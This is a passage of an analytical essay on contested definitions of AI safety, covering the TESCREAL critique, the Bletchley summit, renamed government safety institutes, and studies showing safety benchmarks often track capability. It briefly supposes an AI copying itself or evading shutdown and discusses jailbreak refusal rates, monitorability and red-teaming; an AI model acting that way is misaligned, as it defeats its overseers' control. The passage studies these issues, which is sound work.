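Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), asking why companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They traced the effort to a family of overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym. Bareis and colleagues list them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and extropians were an especially optimistic group of transhumanists. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to bring sudden and radical change. Cosmists look forward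 to intelligence spreading through space. The rationalists are an online community that tries to reason better and has long worried about AI.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, which sought to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In their account, the movements still aim to create superior beings and tend to rank people by intelligence. Followers, they argue, see AGI as the way to a utopia of enhanced posthumans, or as something that could destroy it. This would explain why people who predict paradise and people who predict extinction can both regard AGI as the most important project in history, and why some of them work at the same companies.

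One objection is that an idea's origins don't show it to be false. Ronald Fisher, who popularised the p-value, was a eugenicist, but that is no reason to reject Hoes and Gilardi's statistics. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning also came long before effective altruism or longtermism. And people can fear extinction without being longtermists. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations.

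Origins can still matter in two ways. If experts learned a belief from the same few books and forums, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. And ideas about which future is worth having can influence what people build, whether or not their predictions are right. Neither point shows that a particular engineer holds eugenic views, and the acronym makes it easy to attribute the worst belief it covers to everyone it covers. It also groups people who want AGI as soon as possible with people who want to stop it.

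Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can properly test a system built for a defined task but not one that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can say what its correct behaviour would be. They recommend building systems for specific purposes. A safety researcher could accept the point about testing and conclude that companies should not build AGI until someone solves the problem, which is close to what the pause letter asked for.

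### Assumptions in the research on extinction

Bareis and colleagues examined the reasoning more directly. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 items on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. After removing duplicates and articles that barely discussed the subject, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper to see how it defined AI, how it estimated probabilities, and what it assumed about the economic and political conditions for building dangerous AI.

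Bareis and colleagues found that many papers defined AI by comparing it with humans, and that a considerable proportion brought in consciousness or sentience without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Forecasts were common, with several papers relying on a survey in which experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and one arguing that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none discussed chips, investment, ownership or politics. They concluded that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have", than to dangers policymakers should put first.

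Their warning about numbers is fair, because an estimate of the chance of extinction is a judgement rather than a measurement, even when it is written as a percentage. But forecasts can be too low as well as too high, and forecasters have also underestimated AI, as they did in mathematics. The review approvingly cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth in AI must eventually run into physical limits and scarce resources. That is true, but those limits could lie either below or above the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

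The review's best point is about the missing politics. Whether anyone loses control of an AI system depends partly on who owns it, how fast they want to release it and who can make them stop. The criticism about consciousness is weaker, because a system could copy itself or evade a shutdown without being aware of anything, and a danger can be real even if an argument for it is bad.

The choice of databases also limits the conclusion. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not cover all scientific views, and they cite an earlier observation that books, blogs and other work without peer review dominate this debate. Much technical safety research appears as preprints and company reports. Their account of politics is also loose in places. They credit investor Marc Andreessen with helping to move extinction risk to the centre of American policy, yet describe him as an accelerationist,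 someone who wants AI development to go faster.

### Working on both kinds of harm

Many safety researchers reply that present and predicted harms both need work, and that the two are often connected. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later worked with Gyevnár on a comparison of the ethics and safety literatures, distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, disinformation, surveillance and economic shocks weaken institutions until a further crisis makes them collapse, so someone worried about this kind has good reason to fight present harms. The pause letter cited research on current AI as a contributor to existential risk in the same footnote as "Stochastic Parrots".

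Some remedies address both present harms and extinction risk. Requiring companies to document their training data, admit outside auditors and pay for the damage they cause would help a person misidentified by a face recognition system, and would also make it harder to release a dangerous model in secret. Other remedies address only one of the two problems. A six-month pause would have done nothing for the labellers in Nairobi, and a higher minimum wage in Kenya would not keep a powerful system under control. A government that agrees both problems need work still has to decide how to divide a fixed budget between them.

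In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter with Encode Justice, a youth campaign group. It asked for three US policies to address both current and future harms.

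## How governments came to define AI safety

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Officials needed a definition before they could set an agenda, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined AI safety broadly as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. The harm could be physical, psychological or economic.

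The officials then limited the summit to a small part of that. It would focus on two dangers from "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. These were misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. The officials wrote that they did not want to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international talks and domestic policy could deal with these better.

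This choice of subjects was defensible for a two-day meeting, since the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on the others. It mattered more once Britain set up a permanent AI safety institute that concentrated on the same dangers.

### Who was at Bletchley, and who objected

The UK government's guest list for its AI summit had 46 names under "academia and civil society", 40 from industry, and 27 foreign governments. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in an open letter that it was a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated the letter, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) quoted in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories objected to a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote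 risks. They wrote that people were already losing their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, or getting worse treatment from a lender because of their postcode.

The charge of exclusion was fair in the case of trade unions. None was on the guest list, although the signatories included union federations with tens of millions of members. The charge was less fair in the case of critical researchers. AI Now and Mozilla signed the letter and had places at the summit, as did the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. The guest list doesn't show whose views had influence at the summit, though.

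The AI Safety Summit gave some time to present harms. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, listed four themes for the morning sessions, the last of which was the integration of AI into society, according to *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. She acknowledged that some of the risks were already hurting people. However, the UK government reported in its statement as chair that participants had found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

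On the summit's first day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, offered another definition of AI safety at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, but asked whether other harms were not also existential for the people affected. Her examples were an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased face recognition. She proposed that AI safety must address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

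Harris was using "existential" in two senses. A wrongful imprisonment ruins a life, which is not what safety researchers mean by the word. But her definition of AI safety doesn't depend on this double meaning, because someone can think the two dangers are quite different and still want a government's safety policy to cover both.

### Two institutes change their names

That week both governments announced an AI Safety Institute. The British institute was meant to tackle dangers such as AI-made chemical and biological weapons and losing control of a superintelligent system, as Meyer (2025) recalled in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. The American institute was part of NIST, the standards agency that had tested face recognition. The institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, according to Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the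 definition of ‘AI safety’*. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats these agreements as a sign that companies had persuaded the government to defer to the industry's expertise.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor in a new Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and a new team would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said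 it had concentrated on security from the start.

The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services. A different government unit negotiated the agreement, but the government still had commercial hopes for a company whose models the institute tested for safety. That is a reason to make the test results public, though it doesn't show that anyone softened them.

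Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that supports "socio-technical solutions" to discrimination. Loss of control stayed in the remit, and Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The institute was still testing unreleased models in late 2026.

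The new British remit covered harm done by criminals or enemies, such as bioweapons, fraud and child abuse images. The institute no longer had to concern itself with harm done by organizations using AI in their ordinary business, such as a bank that turns down borrowers because of a biased program or a police force that arrests the wrong man. Critics often describe the two kinds of safety as dealing with future and present harm, but the remit was not divided that way, since fraud and child abuse images are injuring people now.

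The American definition changed more because it had been wider. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had covered housing and work as well as the most advanced models. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to make voluntary agreements with companies and test for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was also to oppose foreign rules that the department considered a needless burden on American technology.

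### A sociotechnical alternative

Four months before Bletchley, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published *AI safety on whose terms?* in the journal *Science* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). Nelson had led the White House's work on its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Lazar and Nelson observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the teams that handled harm from existing products. Governments were following the companies' lead, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson called the field's technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's current and potential dangers. This approach treats a system as the technology together with the people and institutions that use it and the setting in which they use it.

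In Harris's example of the healthcare plan, a technical test would measure how often the insurer's algorithm makes a mistake. A sociotechnical test would also examine whether staff can overrule the algorithm, whether they have time to, how a patient appeals, and whether the insurer saves money when nobody appeals. An algorithm with a low error rate could still do a lot of damage if the insurer made appeals impossible.

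Researchers in both communities took up the idea. Two weeks after the summit, safety and ethics researchers met at a Stanford event that Lazar helped to organise, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). A later *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* cites Lazar and Nelson and finds that the two groups want many of the same things. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that safety engineers have long worked this way. One drawback is that the approach gives a government laboratory much more to examine and no obvious place to stop. Some questions also remain mainly technical, such as whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work.

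People who disagree about what "safety" means can keep working together because each group can interpret the word in its own way. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Tech Policy Press calls this kind of loose, shared idea a "boundary object". The Blueprint treated discrimination as a safety failure, while California's SB 1047 was about mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could satisfy one and fail the other.

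### When safety becomes administration

Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, distrusted even Harris's wide definition. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), he argued that putting every complaint under "safety" turns political questions into administrative ones. A warehouse worker may object that her employer uses AI to watch her all day. Once officials treat this as a safety problem, they will check whether the software is accurate and well documented, without discussing whether her employer should have that power over her.

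As evidence, Chen cited a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration defined a right to safety from "lawless violence" to protect Black Americans from white mobs. Murakawa argues that this gave police violence a kind of approval as long as officers followed procedure. Reform then came to mean making police forces more professional, and prisons grew. The parallel fits the British institute's 2025 remit better than it fits the speech Chen was criticising, because the institute deals with criminal uses of AI and leaves lawful ones to others.

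It is less convincing as a prediction, since workplace inspections are also bureaucratic and have saved many lives. Administration becomes a problem when it replaces a decision that a legislature or the affected people should make. Chen himself agreed that AI should be safe and praised the people making it safer. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) more bluntly expressed a related worry, that the label could give exploitative AI "a veneer of safety".

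### Safety techniques as arguments against regulation

Companies can also use protective technology to argue for weaker rules. Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) takes its framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing programs and copyright. Wu distinguished avoidance, which makes existing law harder or costlier to enforce, from change, which secures more favourable law. Yew and Judge class encryption, decentralised training and synthetic data as possible means of avoidance. They class open-source releases, model tests and alignment techniques (which steer a model towards its developers' or users' intentions) as possible means of change.

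One of their examples is federated learning. Normally a company collects data on its own servers and trains a model there. In federated learning, each user's phone trains a copy of the model on the data already there and sends back only the resulting adjustments. The company combines the adjustments from many phones into one improved model. Users' messages and photos never leave their phones, which is a real gain in privacy.

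In 2021 the draft EU AI Act set requirements for training data in Article 10 and provided for direct access to datasets in Article 64. Google told the European Commission that the law should give priority to privacy techniques like federated learning. It argued that a company using them could not always show that its data met Article 10 or hand the data over under Article 64, because the company would not have direct access to it. An official looking for the source of a discriminatory result would then have no dataset to inspect because of a design the company had chosen.

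Google had identified a real conflict between privacy and inspection, but legislators could have settled it differently, such as by requiring companies to test the finished model on different groups of people. The final Act contained no explicit exemption for these techniques, so the example shows attempted influence more than success. Google had more success with its request to exclude open-source software. The Act exempts open-source systems, with exceptions that include high-risk uses.

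Yew and Judge's argument about safety testing applies more directly to the institutes. The companies' frameworks tie extra safeguards to test results, which assumes that the tests are reliable. Yet in 2024, responding to SB 1047, Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited the immaturity of the science of testing as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year before, OpenAI had called this science "nascent" and urged governments to help it mature. On this view, the tests are reliable enough for companies to base voluntary commitments on them, but not for governments to base laws on them.

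A company can consistently hold both positions because it can revise its own policy far faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But if the tests are immature, the promises that depend on them are weak too, which weakens the case for relying on voluntary schemes such as the White House Accord of September 2026. Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people, and they cannot establish from public statements why a company adopted them. Their label fits best where a company cites a technique while asking for a lighter rule, as Google did in Brussels.

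### AlgorithmWatch's objection to AGI as a policy goal

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue against organising policy around artificial general intelligence (AGI). They first object to determinism, arguing that governments that assume AGI is coming are left to discuss how to align it, when they could be asking what kinds of AI people want and who should build them.

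Müller and Spielkamp also object to how extinction risk is calculated. Like Bareis and colleagues, they distrust forecasts built on experts' opinions. The calculation multiplies the forecast probability by a vast number of future people, so even a small probability outweighs any present concern. This method makes no allowance for rights that can't be traded for benefits elsewhere, though its result looks neutral because nobody wants extinction. It also favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, and Müller and Spielkamp think this is about as plausible a path to catastrophe as misaligned AI.

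Their warning about determinism holds even if AGI is possible, since people would still be deciding to build it. But their objection to the longtermists' arithmetic doesn't address the many people who fear extinction for other reasons. They also call AGI a speculative assumption, though the mathematical results of 2026 have made it much harder to treat very capable systems as a distant hypothesis.

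They go further and claim that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". SB 1047 is a strong counterexample, because large parts of the technology industry fought it, as the AI Now Institute itself complains. Companies may object to talk of catastrophe only when it leads to legal duties.

### Whom the senators heard

The US Senate held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024, before a Judiciary subcommittee. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied their 15 hours of testimony to see how the industry influenced legislators. She classified the witnesses by affiliation, and her list comes to this:

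| Affiliation | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Technology industry together with academia or ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Academia | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants. Her list has 21 names. Eight of them (38%) belong to the industry alone, and the figure reaches 13 (62%) only if everyone with a past or partial connection is included. The larger group includes Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed, and William Saunders, who had left OpenAI. More strikingly, no witness came from a trade union or a civil rights organisation, and nobody spoke for the workers who label data.

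For the main analysis, Leach marked passages, usually about three lines long, and grouped them by theme. She looked for dominant ideas that rested on older visions of technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest. She found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because they carry American values.

Her best evidence concerns AI's benefits. Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Altman was right, however, to expect AI to make new discoveries, as it has since done in mathematics.

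The evidence that senators picked up their ideas from the industry is weaker. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Both were repeating a cliché, and the senators may already have held these beliefs. A search for dominant ideas of a particular kind will also tend to miss testimony that contradicts them. Leach criticises Blumenthal for treating a pause as impossible, yet in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models that never became law but would have restricted development considerably.

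Company testimony can inform lawmakers as well as capture them. In 2023 only the companies knew certain things about their unreleased models, and senators could hardly have learned them without asking. The risk of capture is greater when no other witness has the access needed to contradict an executive, which is an argument for giving outside researchers that access as well as a chance to testify.

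### The case for a narrow remit

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making sure banks lend fairly are different projects and need different names. He suspected that researchers on bias wanted to broaden the term to stop work on preventing extinction. Albergotti compared AI safety with the US workplace safety agency, which would do its job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain redundant workers and cut carbon emissions.

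Specialisation also has practical reasons. Testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon requires scientists who know how such weapons work, and sometimes secret information that a government can't share with a university. Britain's institute works with the defence ministry's laboratory for this reason. Critical researchers have no equivalent expertise or access, whereas a civil rights group can often use public records and complaints to investigate a biased lending program.

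Nelson replied that the British had narrowed a term that had always been wide, and that fraud against older people and young people's mental health concerned both American parties. Harding and Kirk-Giannini likewise want governments to judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits, without ranking bias or privacy below catastrophe by definition. Both sides could accept a wide definition of safety with narrow agencies, just as food and aircraft have different safety inspectors. Critics would then ask Kyle whether his other programmes had the money and powers to deal with discrimination, since a competition that funds promising ideas does not give a rejected borrower anyone to complain to.

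### What the critics changed

The critics were most successful in the United States, where they worked mostly from inside government. Nelson's Blueprint came out a year before Bletchley, so Harris was extending existing American policy when she spoke in London. She also announced that ten foundations had committed an initial $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. For about a year and a half, the American institute had a mandate that matched many critical researchers' own priorities.

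In March 2024 an attendee at a meeting of White House advisers warned Albergotti that a wide definition might make AI safety look like "woke AI" to conservatives. Lutnick's complaint about censorship the following year fits that warning but doesn't prove it right. An administration opposed to regulation might also have cut back an institute with a narrow definition of safety, and Britain's Labour government renounced work on bias at an institute that had never made such work a priority.

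The 2025 changes supported the critics' complaint about who decides what safety means. Ministers redefined both institutes by announcement, much as Google had rewritten its principles. Kyle announced his change at a security conference and explained it to the parliamentary committee in a letter dated ten days later.

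## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Researchers mostly measure AI safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A safety benchmark might contain a few hundred requests for help with fraud or violence and be scored by how often a model refuses. Because every model is given the same test, a developer can compare a new model with its predecessor or a rival.

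### How companies use the scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In its launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), the company called Astra "better aligned" than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". In another post, OpenAI wrote that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to break its own rules.

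OpenAI was more careful in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long report on the model's tests. It explained that earlier models were expected to score lower on its fixed set of jailbreaks because the prompts were aimed at those models. This may partly explain the gap between 59% and 91.5%, although Astra also did better against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training. OpenAI added that error rates on its main safety tests don't represent ordinary use, since it had built those tests from cases its models handled badly. On 9 September it inserted a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The summary has no such caution, though it does disclose that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

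### The "Safetywashing" study

A higher safety score may only mean that a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. Safetywashing means presenting general improvements in AI ability, or ordinary product work, as progress in safety. Their method had three steps:

1. They made a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
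2. They turned each row into a single ability score, using the first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. It captured 70.8% of the variation, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.
3. They ranked the models by ability and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if one order is the reverse of the other.

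The following example, with five models and two ability tests, is invented.

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Ability score | Truthfulness benchmark | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.9 | 35 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.8 | 42 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 25 | −0.4 | 55 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 55 | 0.9 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 2.1 | 70 | 55 |

With only two ability tests whose scores rise together, the first principal component weights them equally, so the ability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the ability ranking except that C and D are swapped, so S is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For resistance to flattery, S is 36 and the correlation is −80%. A company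 that replaced model B with model E could advertise a 28-point gain in truthfulness even if it had only trained a bigger model.

Ren and colleagues found strong correlations in both directions, though not for every benchmark:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
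| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks correlated closely with general ability and computing power. WMDP's strong negative correlation is expected because a model loses points for knowing the answers, but it also shows that some dangers grow with ability.

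The formula used to measure calibration can determine how closely the results track accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another measure, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated.

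Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction a year earlier, so this criticism of the companies came from within the safety field. They blamed corporate public relations, but also academics who relabel ordinary research to win grants, and a habit of counting anything by a famous safety researcher as safety work. Their corporate example was Google DeepMind, which had reported results on the part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, in which the text supplies the answer. BBQ included those questions only as a comparison, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with ability. The correlations show how easily a company could mislead people with such scores, but not that any company meant to.

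### Construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of qualities they cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models. The team included Deborah Raji, who had helped audit commercial face analysis, and researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute.

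The researchers started with 46,114 conference papers and narrowed them down to 522 with keywords and a language model. 29 experts then checked these by hand, leaving 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. An expert answered questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions drawn from it. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

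The percentages are approximate. When two experts rated the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review covered benchmarks of every kind, and 8.1% of them concerned alignment. It left out tests that companies had never submitted for peer review.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% tested only for dangers researchers already knew about, 79% relied on pass or fail rates, and 68% used a single exchange rather than a conversation. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less serious harm. They warned that good scores could create "a false sense of security".

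One of their examples shows that a refusal rate is a poor measure of risk. On one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content. But in a collection of real chats, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of queries and sexual content for 5.93%. Multiplying failure rate by frequency gives roughly one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, an 800-fold difference. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but its formula gives one in 110.) The estimate assumes that real queries are like the benchmark's, and it ignores severity, although a single bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death.

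### Benchmarks that disagree

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues updated both lines of research in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of them usable. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order. Ability benchmarks mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed weakly or not at all. This gap was larger among models released since October 2024. Desai and colleagues caution that "bias" may cover several things that needn't go together, so weak agreement does not necessarily make a benchmark bad.

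They had stronger evidence against one score, accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

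A benchmark's results can depend more on its scoring rule than on its questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected answers from 13 open models to the questions in five benchmarks, then graded every answer by all five benchmarks' rules. ForbiddenQuestions' own rule classed 97.4% of the answers to its questions as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's rule classed about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places whatever the rule, but one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places in the ranking.

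Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program can outscore some AI models on the R-Judge safety benchmark by giving the same answer every time. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each was safe. Of these records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines those two figures as 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. This beat the scores of five of 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

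Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about small studies, including Khan and Hadfield-Menell's. Their results from seven models seemed to show a clear trade-off between two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 when they used 18 models.

### Safety in use

Better benchmarks would not satisfy critics who think a model is the wrong thing to test. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared real failures with the categories in the 2016 paper that had turned worries about AI into engineering questions. Like Lazar and Nelson, they argued that safety is a property of the whole system in use.

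Their clearest case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software did not identify her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. American accident investigators found that managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did, and they blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car's Autopilot but had come to rely on it too much. Testing the software alone would not have revealed Uber's poor supervision of its operators or the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot.

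Raji and Dobbe also describe IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Because privacy laws kept patient records out of reach, Watson was trained on medical guidelines and journals, and its advice was often too general to help. The case illustrates the danger of training and testing a system on substitutes for real data. But it was not a safety accident, since doctors never trusted Watson enough to use it on patients.

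The cases support a wider view of safety, but not Raji and Dobbe's claim that reports of such failures "hardly ever" blame a technical malfunction. They chose only a few cases, and in both crashes the software failed. A test that included people crossing outside crosswalks might have saved the woman in Tempe. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) later made a similar objection to the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park.

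### Red-teaming and reassurance

Red-teaming avoids some weaknesses of a fixed test, because the people paid or invited to make a model misbehave can change their approach as they go. Governments have trusted it heavily. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed research and recent industry cases and found no settled meaning for "red-teaming". They accepted that companies may use it effectively in private, but wrote that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that red-teaming also reassures the public, governments and investors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says the practice has focused on technical flaws in models and neglected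 the wider system.

The criticism that red-teaming is theatre is fair when a company announces only that experts attacked its model. Finding no flaws means little unless outsiders know who looked, for how long and for what. The criticism is less fair to red-teaming itself. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's testers acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the practice and said they try to imitate real attacks on complete products, which is close to what Raji and Dobbe want.

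### What the tests can still do

A safety gain can be real even if it comes from greater ability. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pains is safer with a model that knows more medicine, whatever the developer's reason for improving it. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. They object when a company takes credit for safety work it hasn't done, or ignores the risks that grow with ability.

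Some safety scores also measure more than ability. After adjusting for models' results on two knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues found that models that did less of the work in a set of harmful tasks also resisted jailbreaks better in a separate test. The correlation was +0.72 across 19 models, with a wide margin of error. The harmful-task and jailbreak tests both concern willingness to help with harmful requests, so the result supports a claim about that willingness rather than about safety in general.

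Tests also find faults before release. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the model's standing instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service. But this remedy also supports Raji and Dobbe's argument, because those instructions don't automatically protect people who use the model through another company's product.

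Companies have also brought in outside evaluators. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to attacks together with Gray Swan, a firm that develops such tests. Outsiders have less reason than a developer to choose flattering tests, but they still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could test face analysis products without permission.

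## Military AI and the standards of safety engineering

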